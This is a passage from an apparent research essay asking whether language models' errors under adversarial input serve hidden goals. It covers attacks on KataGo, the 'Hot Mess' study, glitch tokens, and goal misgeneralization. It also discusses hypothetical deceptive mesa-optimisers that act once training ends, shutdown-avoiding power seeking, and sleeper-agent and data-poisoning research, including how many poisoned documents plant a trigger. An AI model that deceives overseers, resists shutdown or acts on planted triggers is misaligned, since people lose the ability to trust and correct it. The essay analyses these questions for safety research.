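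An adversarial input can make things much worse, because the noise can differ between candidates. Suppose the search judges 99 explanations correctly but overrates one bad explanation so much that it gets the highest score. A process that picks the highest score would choose the bad explanation every time, while one that picked at random would choose it 1% of the time. An attacker would only need to find an input for which such an explanation exists and the search considers it.

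Averaging over explanations gives a predictor only limited protection. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so overrating an explanation by 5 nats multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 148. If the predictor overrates one of 100 equally good explanations by this much and scores the rest correctly, that one gets 60% of the total weight.

Extra search that only generates more candidates for the same faulty evaluator will tend to find more candidates that the evaluator scores wrongly. Extra search can correct those errors if it gathers more evidence about each candidate, by checking it against more of the text or following its consequences further. A bigger search in a game-playing program does both, because it considers more lines of play and follows many of them further.

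### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid to surround territory, and they can capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, is far stronger than the best human players. Like AlphaGo, it combines a tree search with a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It learned by playing against itself.

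Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its first successful attack caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

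The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained another attacker against it, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The table shows how often this attack beat the original KataGo, without the passing rule. A "visit" is roughly one position that the tree search examines before KataGo moves.

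| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. More search helped, presumably because it sometimes found the capture in time for KataGo to avoid it. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the decline from 97.3% is clear. In this case, searching further ahead corrected more of the network's errors than it exploited, but came nowhere near removing the weakness.

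The attacker beats KataGo without playing good Go, and it loses to human amateurs. For most of each game the attacker won, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. KataGo's search was still selecting moves that its network rated as likely to win, so the attack had not changed its aim, but the network's estimates were wrong about rings.

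Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the mistake by comparing the network's activations on two boards that differed by one stone, with the ring complete on only one of them. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 diverged sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. These results locate part of the problem, but they don't show whether the network represents the ring incorrectly or represents it correctly and evaluates its safety incorrectly. In a learned evaluation, there may be no sharp line between reading the input and applying the criterion.

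One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one after giving it a nine-stone head start. Ordinary play is far less effective. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 when given a two-stone head start. Shin had studied the program for months, and said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with that advantage.

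The attack also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program. These rates are low, but the attacker was choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo. People have since used the same strategy to beat several other leading programs, so the weakness is common.

### Why the defences kept failing

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it found a variation that won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

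Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, training new attackers against each:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice from attack positions, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
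| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | "Atari" attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same | "Atari" attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| A transformer network in place of KataGo's usual design | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Extra search helped much more against some attacks than others. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. The "atari" attack, named for the many stones it leaves one move from capture, almost stopped working at 4,096 visits.

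In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. The network had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the gift and atari attacks may work by pushing the damage too many moves ahead for the network to detect. That would fit the fact that these attacks work less well against larger searches, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

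In the nine-round defence, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it had just faced, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The next attacker used a ring of a different size, or arranged the stones inside it differently. Human players see little difference between these variations and find them all about equally easy to counter, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next.

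KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual network design was to blame, because it processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might judge large groups badly. The result with the transformer is evidence against this, since a transformer can connect distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that builds such positions, so nothing corrects its mistaken estimate of them.

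They also found that defending against any single, unchanging attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers could find varied attacks with less computing.

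## Whether the deviation would be random or directed

The 2023 remark that an adversarial input would make an optimiser's deviation "essentially random" is ambiguous, because "random" could mean either unpredictable or not directed at any aim of the optimiser. KataGo's loss of its rings is random only in the second sense. It happens in much the same way game after game, and a person who has learned the trick can cause it almost at will, but it serves no aim of KataGo's.

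"Random" could mean four things here: the error's form is unpredictable, the error changes when the model is asked again, it serves no goal, or it is no more likely to do harm than any other error. An error can be random in some of these senses and not others. A calculator that always prints 7 when it should print 4 makes a predictable error that never varies and serves no goal, and whether it does harm depends on what the calculator is used for, such as measuring out medicine. If a burglar chooses houses by rolling dice, his choices are unpredictable and vary from night to night, but he always aims to steal.

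The amount of variation between a next-token predictor's samples is a poor guide to whether its errors serve a goal. Chance enters only when a program picks a token using the model's probabilities. An optimiser disturbed by an adversarial input will produce varied text if it spreads its probability over many wrong tokens, but text that hardly varies if it puts 99% on one wrong token.

### What the 2023 argument supports

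*No, really, it predicts next tokens* gives the argument in a few sentences, but the steps seem clear. Offline training directs any optimiser in the network toward good predictions, and it never rewards a second goal that applies only to strange inputs. When an adversarial input disrupts the search for good predictions, there is no other goal to replace it, so nothing pushes the errors on different inputs in a common direction.

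This supports calling the failure random in the sense of "serving no goal", but not in either of the first two senses. A faulty search can fail in very regular ways, as the number-sequence networks did when they paired each output with the wrong input.

The commenter in the thread also concluded that the output in an ordinary adversarial example is "just wrong, but not wrong in an optimized way, so not dangerous". That goes too far, because a model without a goal can still do damage by accident, even though it won't pick errors for the damage they do.

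The commenter who compared training with evolution expected an inner optimiser's preferences to be "essentially arbitrary" relative to the loss. That implies a directed deviation, whereas the author predicted an "essentially random" one. If chance sets the goal once, during training, the goal then stays in the weights, and a hundred adversarial inputs could all push behaviour in the same direction, even though nobody could have guessed that direction beforehand. The deviation would be random in the author's sense only if each input disturbed the optimiser in its own way.

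### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total:

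error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

They computed error-incoherence in several ways and found similar patterns. The easiest to follow uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one. Suppose a question has four options and A is right. The right answer is written as (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer B as (0, 1, 0, 0), so a model that answers B has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. If the model always answers B, its average answer is also B, so all the error is bias and the error-incoherence is 0.

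If the model chooses evenly among B, C and D, its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The squared bias is 1 + 3 × (⅓)² = 4/3. The total error is still 2, so the variance is 2/3 and the error-incoherence is only 1/3. It is this low because the model consistently misses the right answer, even though it chooses evenly among the wrong ones.

| Behaviour when A is right | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
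| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly among B, C and D | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Evenly among all four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D evenly | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

When errors are rare, the measure barely distinguishes repeated mistakes from scattered ones, because most of the variance comes from switching between right and wrong. In the last two rows, a model that is usually right scores 0.90 if it always makes the same mistake and 0.93 if its mistakes are completely scattered.

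A base model can also show error-incoherence without departing from its trained objective. Suppose people write "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and a model predicts exactly that. If "yes" is the intended answer and a program samples from the model's probabilities, the error-incoherence is 0.70.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about the models' attitudes to things like being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also varied the worked examples in the prompt for the science and general-knowledge questions.

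Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Error-incoherence fell slightly when the researchers configured the models to allow more reasoning, except in Sonnet 4.

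Averaging several answers reduced it much more reliably. With o4-mini on the science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging partly cancels scattered errors but doesn't remove a mistake that all the answers share.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Accuracy improved at every level of difficulty. Sonnet 4's answers to a question about being disconnected were among the most variable, switching between the two options in almost every sample.

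Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

A separate experiment by Hägele and colleagues is closer to the case of a disturbed optimiser. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by taking small steps downhill. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others, which made the descent harder. They recorded 20,000 runs as strings of digits and trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next digit. The trained networks then made their own descents, with each predicted step determining the next position.

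The researchers started each network from 4,096 points and ran it for 2,048 steps. They always took the most likely digit, so the variance came from the different starting points rather than from sampling. This makes the result more informative about goals than the multiple-choice results. If a network had learned the wrong target, its runs would tend to gather there, and the error would be mostly bias. If it had learned the right target but descended unreliably, its runs would scatter around the true lowest point.

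Both bias and scatter shrank in larger networks, but bias shrank much faster, so most of the remaining error was scatter. At every network size, error-incoherence rose as the descent went on. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This supports the 2023 argument, because the networks learned by offline next-token prediction and their errors did not converge on another target. But they had little opportunity to learn one. Every training run headed for the same lowest point, so no other goal fitted the data equally well. The imitated search also ran across many outputs, whereas the optimiser in question would work within a single forward pass.

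### The dispute over the study

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected that the study used "incoherence" in a technical sense but drew conclusions that relied on the ordinary one. In the post's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" by this measure but would hardly ever make a mistake, and its score would be no reason to think it harmless. The post also disputed the claim about size, noting that in the Gemma3 models, which the study also tested, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

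The point about the imitation experiment was that bias can come from lack of ability. A small network that stops halfway down the bowl is biased, but not because it is optimising for a different endpoint.

One reader of the post objected that excellent play can look incoherent, since the best strategy against a strong opponent in a game such as rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random. Another thought the result about difficulty was trivial, because harder tasks cause more ordinary mistakes of every kind, so the share of error due to variance will rise unless goal-directed errors also become more common. This second objection is weaker against the findings on model size, since larger models make fewer mistakes overall.

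In the comments, one of the researchers accepted part of the criticism. The researcher wrote that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent systems. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post lists the need for clearly defined right answers as a limitation.

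In a later reply, one of the researchers defended the main conclusions, arguing that error-incoherence had clearly risen with intelligence in two of three settings. The researcher also argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. The first point is weaker than it sounds because one of the two settings was the imitation experiment, and the other was a survey in which 11 people ranked various AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence or by coherence. The second point holds for a model that misbehaves every time, but a model that does the same wrong thing on one try in ten would have an error-incoherence of 0.90, as the table shows.

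A second LessWrong critic questioned the comparison of long and short answers to the same question. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a longer chain could make a plausible case for any of them. The questions themselves would then make longer answers vary more, whatever model was answering. The study's data cannot rule this out.

A commenter on the first critique gave the best defence, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal would usually identify which action served that goal and have no reason to choose at random. Its failures should therefore be consistent, so scattered failures are some evidence against this kind of system, though the commenter called that evidence extremely weak. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* takes the observations seriously but denies that they justify shifting effort from constraining wrong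 goals to preventing accidents.

Hägele and colleagues didn't use adversarial inputs, which is the larger gap for this question. Their prompts varied only in the worked examples, and they didn't search for text that would make the models fail. The main models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the results are about the everyday failures of reasoning models, not those of a base model under attack.

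### Errors with a pattern but no goal

Adversarial examples in image recognition are much less random than they look. One altered picture often fools several networks, including ones the attacker had no access to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs very slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. But a new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

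The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with cats in natural photographs, even though people don't notice them. Networks trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns, so an attacker who alters those patterns can fool all of them. The errors are predictable and repeatable, but a network that calls a dog a cat because it relies on faint textures isn't pursuing a goal.

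The regression attacks described earlier transferred well between small networks and badly between large ones, so similar training doesn't always lead to shared weaknesses. The evidence on language models is also mixed. Hägele and colleagues cite research in which larger models made more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. They also cite a finding that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 70% of individual predictions when they differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training.

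A language model can receive tokens that were probably absent from its training text. GPT-3's token list, for example, was drawn up for an earlier model and included odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". When users asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, the models often produced an unrelated word instead.

One experimenter compared the probabilities that several OpenAI models gave after such a request. Two of the models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came from further training of the same base model, code-davinci-002. The table shows the probability of beginning the answer with "dis" (as in "disperse") or "dist" (as in "distribute"):

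| Model | "dis" | "dist" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002 | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.99% | almost 0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| Highest among four other base models | 0.04% | 0.06% |

The error clearly came from the shared base model. Smaller models were also linked to their own base models, though the link was often weaker, and two of the further-trained models matched none of the candidates. A model's response to meaningless input can therefore be specific enough to identify the base model it came from.

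It also shows that consistency can be misleading evidence of a goal. The base model split most of its probability between two wrong answers, and each of its descendants became almost certain of one of them. Over repeated samples, the descendants' error is nearly all bias, but answering "distribute" serves no apparent purpose.

The experiment came from a proposal to use such fingerprints to recognise mesa-optimisers early in training, so that developers could stop the run before the model became dangerous. A commenter pointed out that the fingerprints may only reflect meaningless differences in the random initial weights. To detect a goal, the method would have to ignore such differences and respond only to those that affect what a model pursues.

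### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In other cases, a network's errors do serve a common goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to run and jump through a video game level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the far right. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills and was using them to reach the wrong place.

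This deviation is directed, because the agent's errors all lead to the same end and it adjusts its movements to get around obstacles. That adjustment distinguishes a goal from a habit. Leela's preference for safe moves also pushes its errors in one direction, but there is no sign that Leela would find a new route to safety if the usual safe move stopped being safe.

The agent's mistake was possible because two goals, "reach the coin" and "go right", earned the same reward in training. A next-token predictor could make a similar mistake if another goal fit the training text as well as prediction does. There are probably fewer such goals for a predictor than for the agent, because training scores a predictor on every token and never rewards it for changing the text, whereas the agent earned its reward only by reaching the coin.

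But some alternatives could survive. Suppose that in all the training text, confident statements were also true. A predictor could then learn to favour either what is true or what sounds confident, and the two would differ only on unfamiliar text. If it learned to favour what sounds confident, its errors on such text would all lean towards confident continuations. This would count as a goal rather than a habit if the predictor found new ways to produce confident text when the familiar phrases no longer worked.

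The coin-game agent would have low error-incoherence if it played the same altered level many times. The commenter who defended Hägele and colleagues used the agent as an example of the consistent failure that their measure is supposed to detect. The measure detects this case, but it also gives the calculator that always prints 7 a similar score.

### Would a goal drawn at random be harmless?

Suppose that an adversarial input did give the optimiser a new, random goal. Many different goals, including pointless ones like stacking stones, call for the same first steps.

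Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes, and its goal gives each of the four outcomes a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution. Being switched off will be the best outcome for one in four such goals, so the agent will want to stay on in the other three cases. If staying on leads to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, being switched off is best for only 1% of goals. The agent usually wants to stay on because that leaves it more outcomes to choose from, even though none of these goals refers to survival.

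Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In environments with certain symmetries, the best behaviour for most reward functions is to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. If a hundred adversarial inputs each gave an agent a different random goal, it might still try to stay switched on in most cases, so its behaviour could look directed even though its goals were random.

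Turner has since warned against reading too much into these theorems. They describe agents that behave optimally for a given reward function, and a trained network isn't necessarily one. Training also doesn't draw goals evenly from all possible reward functions. The theorems show what follows if a system pursues a randomly chosen goal very well, but not how likely training is to produce such a system.

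The agent in the example has goals about outcomes in the world and can plan how to reach them. A disturbed predictor probably doesn't meet this further condition. A direct optimiser for prediction scores explanations of a text, and if an input scrambled those scores, it would still be scoring explanations, but differently. If a disturbance gave each of 50,000 tokens a random score and the network output the highest-scoring one, it would say "no" to a shutdown threat about once in 50,000 times. The optimiser's work ends with the forward pass, so no token leaves it with more options than any other.

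Random damage to a search for good predictions would usually produce nonsense rather than an attempt to gain power. But if the optimiser already had a wider aim, such as making its predictions come true, a disturbance could change which state of the world it preferred.

A random error can still do great harm if the output is a dose of medicine or a command to a power plant. A person who searches for adversarial inputs can also choose which error to cause, as the regression attacks showed. The network's errors would then consistently serve the attacker's goal rather than one of the network's own.

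### How to test for a shared aim

Collecting many deviations and checking whether they serve a common aim would give more direct evidence about the 2023 claim than repeated sampling does. The imitation experiment did something similar for one very simple task, with ordinary inputs.

The tester first needs to know the right probabilities. Ordinary text doesn't supply them, particularly for strange inputs, but if a program with known rules writes the text, the tester can calculate how likely each continuation is. The tester then searches for inputs on which the model's probabilities are far from the right ones. The search should look for large errors of any kind, because searching for a particular wrong token would build the tester's own aim into the results.

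The tester can then score each deviation against a candidate aim, such as keeping the text going:

d = Σ (q(t) − p(t)) × u(t)

Here q(t) is the model's probability for token t, p(t) is the correct probability, and u(t) is 1 if the token would serve the aim and 0 if it wouldn't. Suppose the aim is to keep the text going, and "no" would do that. If the correct probability of "no" is 10% and the model gives it 40%, then d = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the errors are unrelated to the aim, the average of d over many inputs should be close to zero. With 400 inputs and a typical spread of 0.2, chance alone would move the average by about 0.2/√400 = 0.01, so an average of 0.03 would be hard to attribute to chance.

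The deviation could still be a habit, such as outputting "no" too often because the word is common. The tester can separate the two explanations, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, by using inputs where "no" keeps the text going in one half and "yes" does in the other. A network with a habit of outputting "no" at the expense of "yes" would score 0.3 in the first half and −0.3 in the second, for an average of zero. A network whose outputs were directed at keeping the text going would score above zero in both.

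A tester who tries enough candidate aims will find one that seems to fit by chance. With 100 candidates and a 5% significance threshold, about five will pass even if the network has no goal, so each apparent success needs a second test on new inputs. Failing to find a shared aim would be evidence only against the aims the tester thought of, on the inputs the search could reach.

Finally, the tester should repeat the procedure on several networks trained from different random weights, and score each one separately. If the commenter in the 2023 thread is right that an inner optimiser's preferences are arbitrary, one network's errors might favour longer texts and another's shorter ones. Averaging their scores would give a result near zero and make the directed deviations look random.

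## Hidden goals and simulated characters as sources of directed deviation

If a test found that a model's errors served a common aim, that aim would have to come from something other than a search for the best prediction, because offline training gives such a search no other aim. Some process in the network might have a hidden goal, predict well on ordinary text, and act on the goal only when it meets a rare input. An unusual input might also make the model simulate a character with goals about the world when nothing in the text justifies it.

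### A demon that predicts text

In *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, Adam Scherlis imagines a model with a hidden goal. He treats training as a search through possible programs for one that predicts text well. The search happens to find a program that simulates a demon called Azazel. It tells him he is inside a language model, shows him the text and outputs whatever he wants. Azazel wants ten trillion paperclips. He predicts accurately throughout training, because otherwise gradient descent would abandon the program. Once people are using the model for important decisions, he works out from their prompts that training is over and starts writing whatever will turn the economy into a paperclip factory.

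During training, this program would have the same loss as an honest predictor, because its outputs would be the same. Scherlis assumes that the search favours simple programs, but one commenter argued that a program that just predicts text would almost have to be simpler than one that simulates a genius who wants something else and decides to predict text as a means to it.

Some arithmetic helps here. A standard way to express a preference for simplicity is to halve a program's weight for every extra bit of length. Suppose the plain predictor takes P bits, and the demon adds M bits of planning machinery and k bits that specify his goal. There are 2ᵏ possible goals of that length, so all the demon programs together have a weight of

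2ᵏ × 2^−(P + M + k) = 2^−(P + M)

compared with 2^−P for the plain predictor. In the 2023 thread on *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a commenter argued that there are few ways to predict the next token but many kinds of paperclip an AI could want. That is true, but the number of goals only cancels the cost of specifying one. The cost of the machinery remains. If M is 20, the demons get about a millionth of the weight, and if M is 100 they get about 10⁻³⁰.

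M could be small if the network already plans on behalf of simulated characters and a hidden goal could reuse that planning ability. The demon might also save some of the P bits by working out what the predictor has stored, but he would have to repeat that work in every forward pass, within a fixed number of layers.

Other commenters rejected the comparison of training to a program search, because gradient descent does not draw programs at random and keep those with a low loss. One guessed that a language model is more like a fuzzy lookup table of shallow patterns, each of which adds its own prediction, and that this would make a demon unlikely. Another gave personal guesses, with more than 90% confidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimisers in some weak sense, but 75% confidence that, without fine-tuning, training GPT-like models does not tend to produce mesa-optimisers that act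 as agents.

### A goal that acts once in a trillion tokens

A commenter in the 2023 thread imagined a version that doesn't need a cunning demon, in which a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance, at each token, of writing a certain keyword. Once the keyword is in its input, the model stops predicting and maximises paperclips. The commenter then supposed that the paperclip process runs all the time and writes the keyword only when it detects an exceptionally good opportunity.

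If the model gives the keyword the same tiny probability at every position, its training loss rises by only about 10⁻¹² nats per token. The model doesn't write its own text during offline training, so the loss rises only because of the probability set aside for the keyword. Yet a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would produce the keyword about once a day.

Waiting for an opportunity costs more. Suppose an apparent opportunity occurs once in 10¹² tokens of training text, and the model then bets so heavily on the keyword that the actual next token gets a probability of two in a billion. The penalty on that token is 20 nats, which adds

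20 / 10¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats

to the average loss. Networks the size of GPT-2 gave up 0.02 nats on the current token to prepare for later ones, which is a billion times more. A training run of 10¹³ tokens would include about ten such opportunities, so training would hardly oppose the deviation.

The post's author replied that gradient descent adjusts every weight, so it would remove a process that didn't help prediction. The commenter thought the main benefit of removing it would be freeing some neurons, and that a large network has plenty to spare. The author asked whether anyone would expect part of a network to stay blank for that reason.

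The commenter also suggested that the same neurons might serve both the predictor and the paperclip process. In an extreme case, the network could run the two together under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. Any small change would then ruin both, so gradient descent could not remove one and keep the other. The author answered that the network would probably start memorising the cases where the combined process failed, but accepted that the result might then be stable. The author ultimately conceded that a hidden goal might persist if it ever came to exist, but not that training would create one.

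Gradient descent could build such a mechanism only if each step improved prediction or the whole mechanism arose by chance. The author found neither plausible. If the mechanism needs 100 yes-or-no settings to be correct, and none helps until all are in place, the chance of it arising at random is again about 10⁻³⁰.

The commenter described how this might happen. Suppose a network splits its characters between its left and right halves, runs one from each half, and then chooses between their outputs. One character in the left half is a paperclip maximiser pretending to be a language model, and it detects useful patterns that the right half misses. Training therefore improves it, and eventually it becomes a permanent part of the network. The author replied that training would keep the part that detects the patterns and discard the part that pursues paperclips. The commenter admitted that the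 story was vague speculation, but thought it showed that nobody could assume this region was safe.

The author found a different route easier to imagine. If a model could query an outside tool during training, part of the network might learn to exploit the tool because the results improved its predictions. If the tool had a bug that let it send requests to the web, that part of the network would already tend to exploit whatever it was connected to. This route requires interaction, so it doesn't apply to a base model that learns from fixed text.

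The commenter seems right that training would be slow to remove a goal that almost never affected the output. The author has the better argument about how such a goal would arise, because the commenter never explained why wanting paperclips would help with prediction.

### What planted triggers show

Researchers can test whether a hidden behaviour persists by planting one. In the thread, the author expected substantial further training to remove planted backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is evidence against this. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then act maliciously. The behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models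 to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the behaviour.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that these researchers planted the behaviour after the main training on text, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues instead put the malicious data into the main training text. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned, and then gave the models the usual training for assistants.

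A trigger that makes the model write gibberish survived this training and worked on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the model's text was indistinguishable in quality from that of clean models. The trigger still had an effect when only 0.001% of the training text, about a million tokens, was poisoned. A trigger that makes the model repeat private instructions also survived. So did planted beliefs that need no trigger, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. A trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not survive.

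In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a trigger that makes a model output gibberish. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

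They also planted a trigger that switches a model's output from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The trigger weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Similar-looking strings did not set it off.

If 100 documents are too few to teach a network a simple trigger, ten corrections in 10¹³ tokens are probably too few to remove the one-in-a-trillion goal. The comparison is rough, because unlearning a behaviour may take more or fewer examples than learning it, and each poisoned document contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish to learn from.

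Planting a trigger does not show that one could arise spontaneously. The attacker writes text in which the behaviour follows the trigger, so each step towards learning the behaviour lowers the loss. The result doesn't deviate from the trained objective, because the model correctly predicts what followed the trigger in its training text. With ordinary text, steps towards a hidden paperclip goal don't lower the loss in this way. Most of these planted behaviours are fixed responses rather than goals. There is no sign that a model trained to write gibberish after a keyword would look for another way to do so if someone blocked the first.

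### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards good imitation. They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve a subroutine that hijacks the imitator for its own purposes.

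One of these arguments, which they trace to Yudkowsky in 2008, is about a direct optimiser for prediction. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions must aim at accuracy. Control over humanity would help with most aims, so the process that makes the decisions would try to gain it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this process could believe its choices affect only the calculation behind the current prediction, or that they also affect the Earth through the computer running the calculation. Both beliefs fit its experience, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before the calculation ended. The first belief is simpler, so the process would have no reason to try to influence the world.

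Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a network must know a great deal about the Earth and its computers to predict people well, that knowledge isn't enough for choosing between actions. To choose, the process has to work out what would follow from actions it never takes. That requires an extra rule linking its options to the state of one particular machine, and the laws of physics don't supply that rule. This seems a good reason to expect narrow beliefs from a process that has only ever made predictions. But a network trained on many descriptions of language models might need only a short rule to make the link.

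They argue that gradient descent should gradually remove a deceptive agent like Azazel, whatever he does. During training, his only useful contribution is to approve the output of whatever part of the network imitates people, and as they put it, "A rock could do that." A function that always approves would do equally well, and the weights that make up the agent would be more useful elsewhere. He couldn't protect himself by steering the changes to his weights, because approving is the only choice he can safely make.

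Cohen and Hutter extend this to agents that share weights with the imitator. A network that has learned to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio clips will gradually lose the second ability if training continues only on pictures. They expect a hidden goal to fade in the same way. This partly answers the commenter who thought shared neurons would protect such a goal, but it doesn't address the extreme case of encryption. The fading could still be slow if the network used the weights for little else, and Cohen and Hutter say their argument is not conclusive.

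Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues that the agent could be inside one of the predictor's explanations of the text. In this explanation, intelligent beings in some other world broadcast data that matches ours and plan to insert a well-timed mistake that serves their interests. A predictor that accepted this explanation would reproduce the mistake, so its output would serve the beings' goal even though its search had worked as usual. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from all those worth influencing. An explanation without the beings would also have to single out our world, but it could do so directly and would therefore be simpler.

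The basic argument for imitation learning assumes that the system imitates people well, so it doesn't cover adversarial inputs. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* concedes that the approach's safety depends on the model generalising properly.

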